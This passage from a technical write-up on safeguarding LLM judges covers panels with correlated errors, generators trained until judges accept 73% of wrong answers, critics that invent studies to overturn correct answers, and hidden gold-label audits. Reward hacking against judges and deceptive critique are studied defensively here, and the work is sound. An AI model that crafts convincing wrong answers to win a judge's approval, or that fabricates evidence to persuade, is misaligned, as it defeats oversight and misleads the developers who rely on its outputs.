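| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half the answers matched the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. The drop was smaller when the wrong reference was plausible. Larger models weren't consistently better at following the reference, and neither detailed instructions nor worked examples solved the problem.

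This test measures whether a judge obeys its reference, but a judge that refuses to follow an absurd reference may be helping its user. A judge that holds a false belief and rejects a true reference is a greater danger. Another test by Lee and colleagues is mildly reassuring about that. On questions the judge had answered wrongly, it followed the true reference almost as well as a reference that matched its own wrong answer, perhaps because it was less sure of its answers to these questions.

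GPT-5's result may not hold for newer models. *Task Matters* (2025) found that GPT-5.2 had the steepest drop in performance on one task when the supplied text contradicted what it had learned, though that task didn't involve judging answers. When answers are short enough, the safest option is to have a program compare them with the reference.

### Adding more judges

Judges tend to accept the same wrong answers, so requiring a panel to be unanimous is a weaker safeguard than it would be if their errors were independent. With independent errors, three judges who each accepted half of the wrong answers would all accept only one in eight.

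In Zhou's self-play experiment, a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges accepted an answer only if all three agreed. In one run, the panel still accepted 55% of the trained generator's wrong answers, compared with the 47% expected if the judges' errors were independent. Llama alone accepted 57%, so the other two judges caught almost none of the wrong answers it missed. Over three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65%.

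Zhou explains this with a *shared signal*. Suppose each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it is. Then, even if the judges are otherwise independent, the share of wrong answers that all three accept is at least the product of their separate false-positive rates, and usually more.

For example, suppose half of the wrong answers are convincing, and each judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of the wrong answers overall. All three accept 36.5% of them, compared with 12.5% if their errors were independent. If training makes all the wrong answers convincing, a panel that requires all three approvals accepts 73%. A majority vote does worse, accepting 50% before training and 97% after. No voting rule that counts each approval in an answer's favour can reliably reject answers that all the judges find convincing.

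Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. A larger Qwen judge that took no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%.

Panels do better when the generator hasn't been trained to win their approval. Zhou's three judges separately accepted 26%, 45% and 60% of wrong programs from an untrained generator, but all three accepted only 16%. That was still more than twice the 7% expected if the judges erred independently. Taking a panel's median score helps less. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three judges never beat the best single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points, although the comparison favoured the single judge because it was chosen using the same data.

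Requiring unanimity has worked better in proof grading. In Grayzel's olympiad test, it made the accepted proofs more likely to be sound, but it also rejected more good ones. Barkallah and colleagues apply the same principle to a single judge by repeating its check and rejecting a proof if any run finds an error. Using several judges works when they miss different errors, and repeating one judge's check works when it catches an error in only some runs.

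Repeating the judging can't help if the judge misses the same error every time. On the refereed research proofs, ordinary judging found 54% of the errors in one run and hardly any more in later runs. If each run had missed errors independently, two runs would have found 79%. Training against a judge creates the same problem, because it rewards the errors that the judge misses most consistently.

### Using a critique without trusting it

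A separate critic is most useful when it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge checks its objections, as in Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings. The critic should therefore give the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which a program fails. If the critic only makes a general claim that the reasoning is flawed, the judge has to trust the critic instead of the generator.

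The critique may itself be wrong. In *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions, then told them to assess a critique carefully and change their answers only if warranted. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 76.0% when the critic objected without giving a reason.

When the critic always objected and invented studies or statistics to support its objections, accuracy fell to 54.6%. Based on the published rates, for every 100 questions this critic corrected about 2 wrong answers and overturned about 44 correct ones. The reasoning model o4-mini was much harder to mislead, and its accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.4%. But on harder science questions, persuasive critiques aimed only at its correct answers reduced its accuracy from 68.7% to 54.3%.

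A more capable critic can be more misleading. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 68.0% when it was its own critic, and to 60.4% when GPT-4.1 was the critic and used invented evidence. The two critics had almost the same effect when they used a conversational style.

These models were defending or revising their own answers, so the figures don't show how often a separate judge would be misled. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) suggests that this difference matters. Models gained the most accuracy, 24.6 percentage points, when they compared an answer and a rebuttal as a fresh evaluation task instead of receiving the rebuttal as a reply in the conversation. A developer should therefore give the answer and critique to a judge in a new session. If the judge must choose between two answers, it should see a critique of each, because a false objection to only the correct answer could lead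 it to choose the wrong one.

### Limiting the number of samples

None of these safeguards removes every convincing error, so a developer who samples many answers may still select a wrong one. In Zhou's programming test, committing first eliminated the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap when there was one program per problem, but a 23-point gap remained when there were 16 programs per problem.

A developer can use questions with known correct answers to choose how many answers to sample. For each question, the generator writes a large pool of answers, and the judge picks a winner from random subsets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the winner's accuracy stops rising at eight, the developer has no reason to sample more.

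A low limit also makes it more likely that the pool for a hard problem contains no correct answer. If only one answer in 50 is correct, a pool of eight contains a correct answer about 15% of the time, compared with 73% for a pool of 64. The limit should therefore be set using questions about as hard as those the system will face.

### Checking the judge against hidden gold labels

Any of these safeguards can stop working as the generator changes. Zhou's *hidden-anchor audit* is a way to check whether they still work. The developer sets aside questions with gold labels and keeps the labels out of all prompts and training rewards. At regular intervals, the current generator answers the questions, the judge assesses the answers, and a program compares the verdicts with the labels.

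The audit should report the false-positive and true-positive rates as well as the judge–truth gap, which can be small simply because the generator makes few errors. It should also use fresh answers each time, because answers from before training would not show whether errors have since become more convincing.

The number of wrong answers determines how precisely the false-positive rate can be measured. With 100 wrong answers, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. A generator that is right 20% of the time produces 100 wrong answers from 125 questions, but one that is right 95% of the time needs about 2,000 questions.

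Checking only whether the judge agrees with itself isn't enough. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found two judges in commercial use that gave highly repeatable verdicts but had severe position bias.

A few answers of known quality can expose a bad judge when a full set of gold labels would cost too much. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, includes three control answers for each case: the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. The second control is especially useful here because it is a competent legal answer to the wrong question, so a judge that gives it a high mark is probably rewarding legal style. But none of the controls is a plausible but wrong analysis of the right case, so a judge could handle all three correctly and still accept convincing errors.

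An audit also becomes less reliable if the developer keeps choosing models or judge instructions by their audit scores, because the choices gradually adapt to the audit's questions. Replacing some of the questions for each audit reduces this problem. For research-level work, however, new gold labels require experts, who may disagree. Barkallah and colleagues kept only 16 of 39 refereed proofs, after removing one system's error-filled proofs and those on which the referees disagreed.
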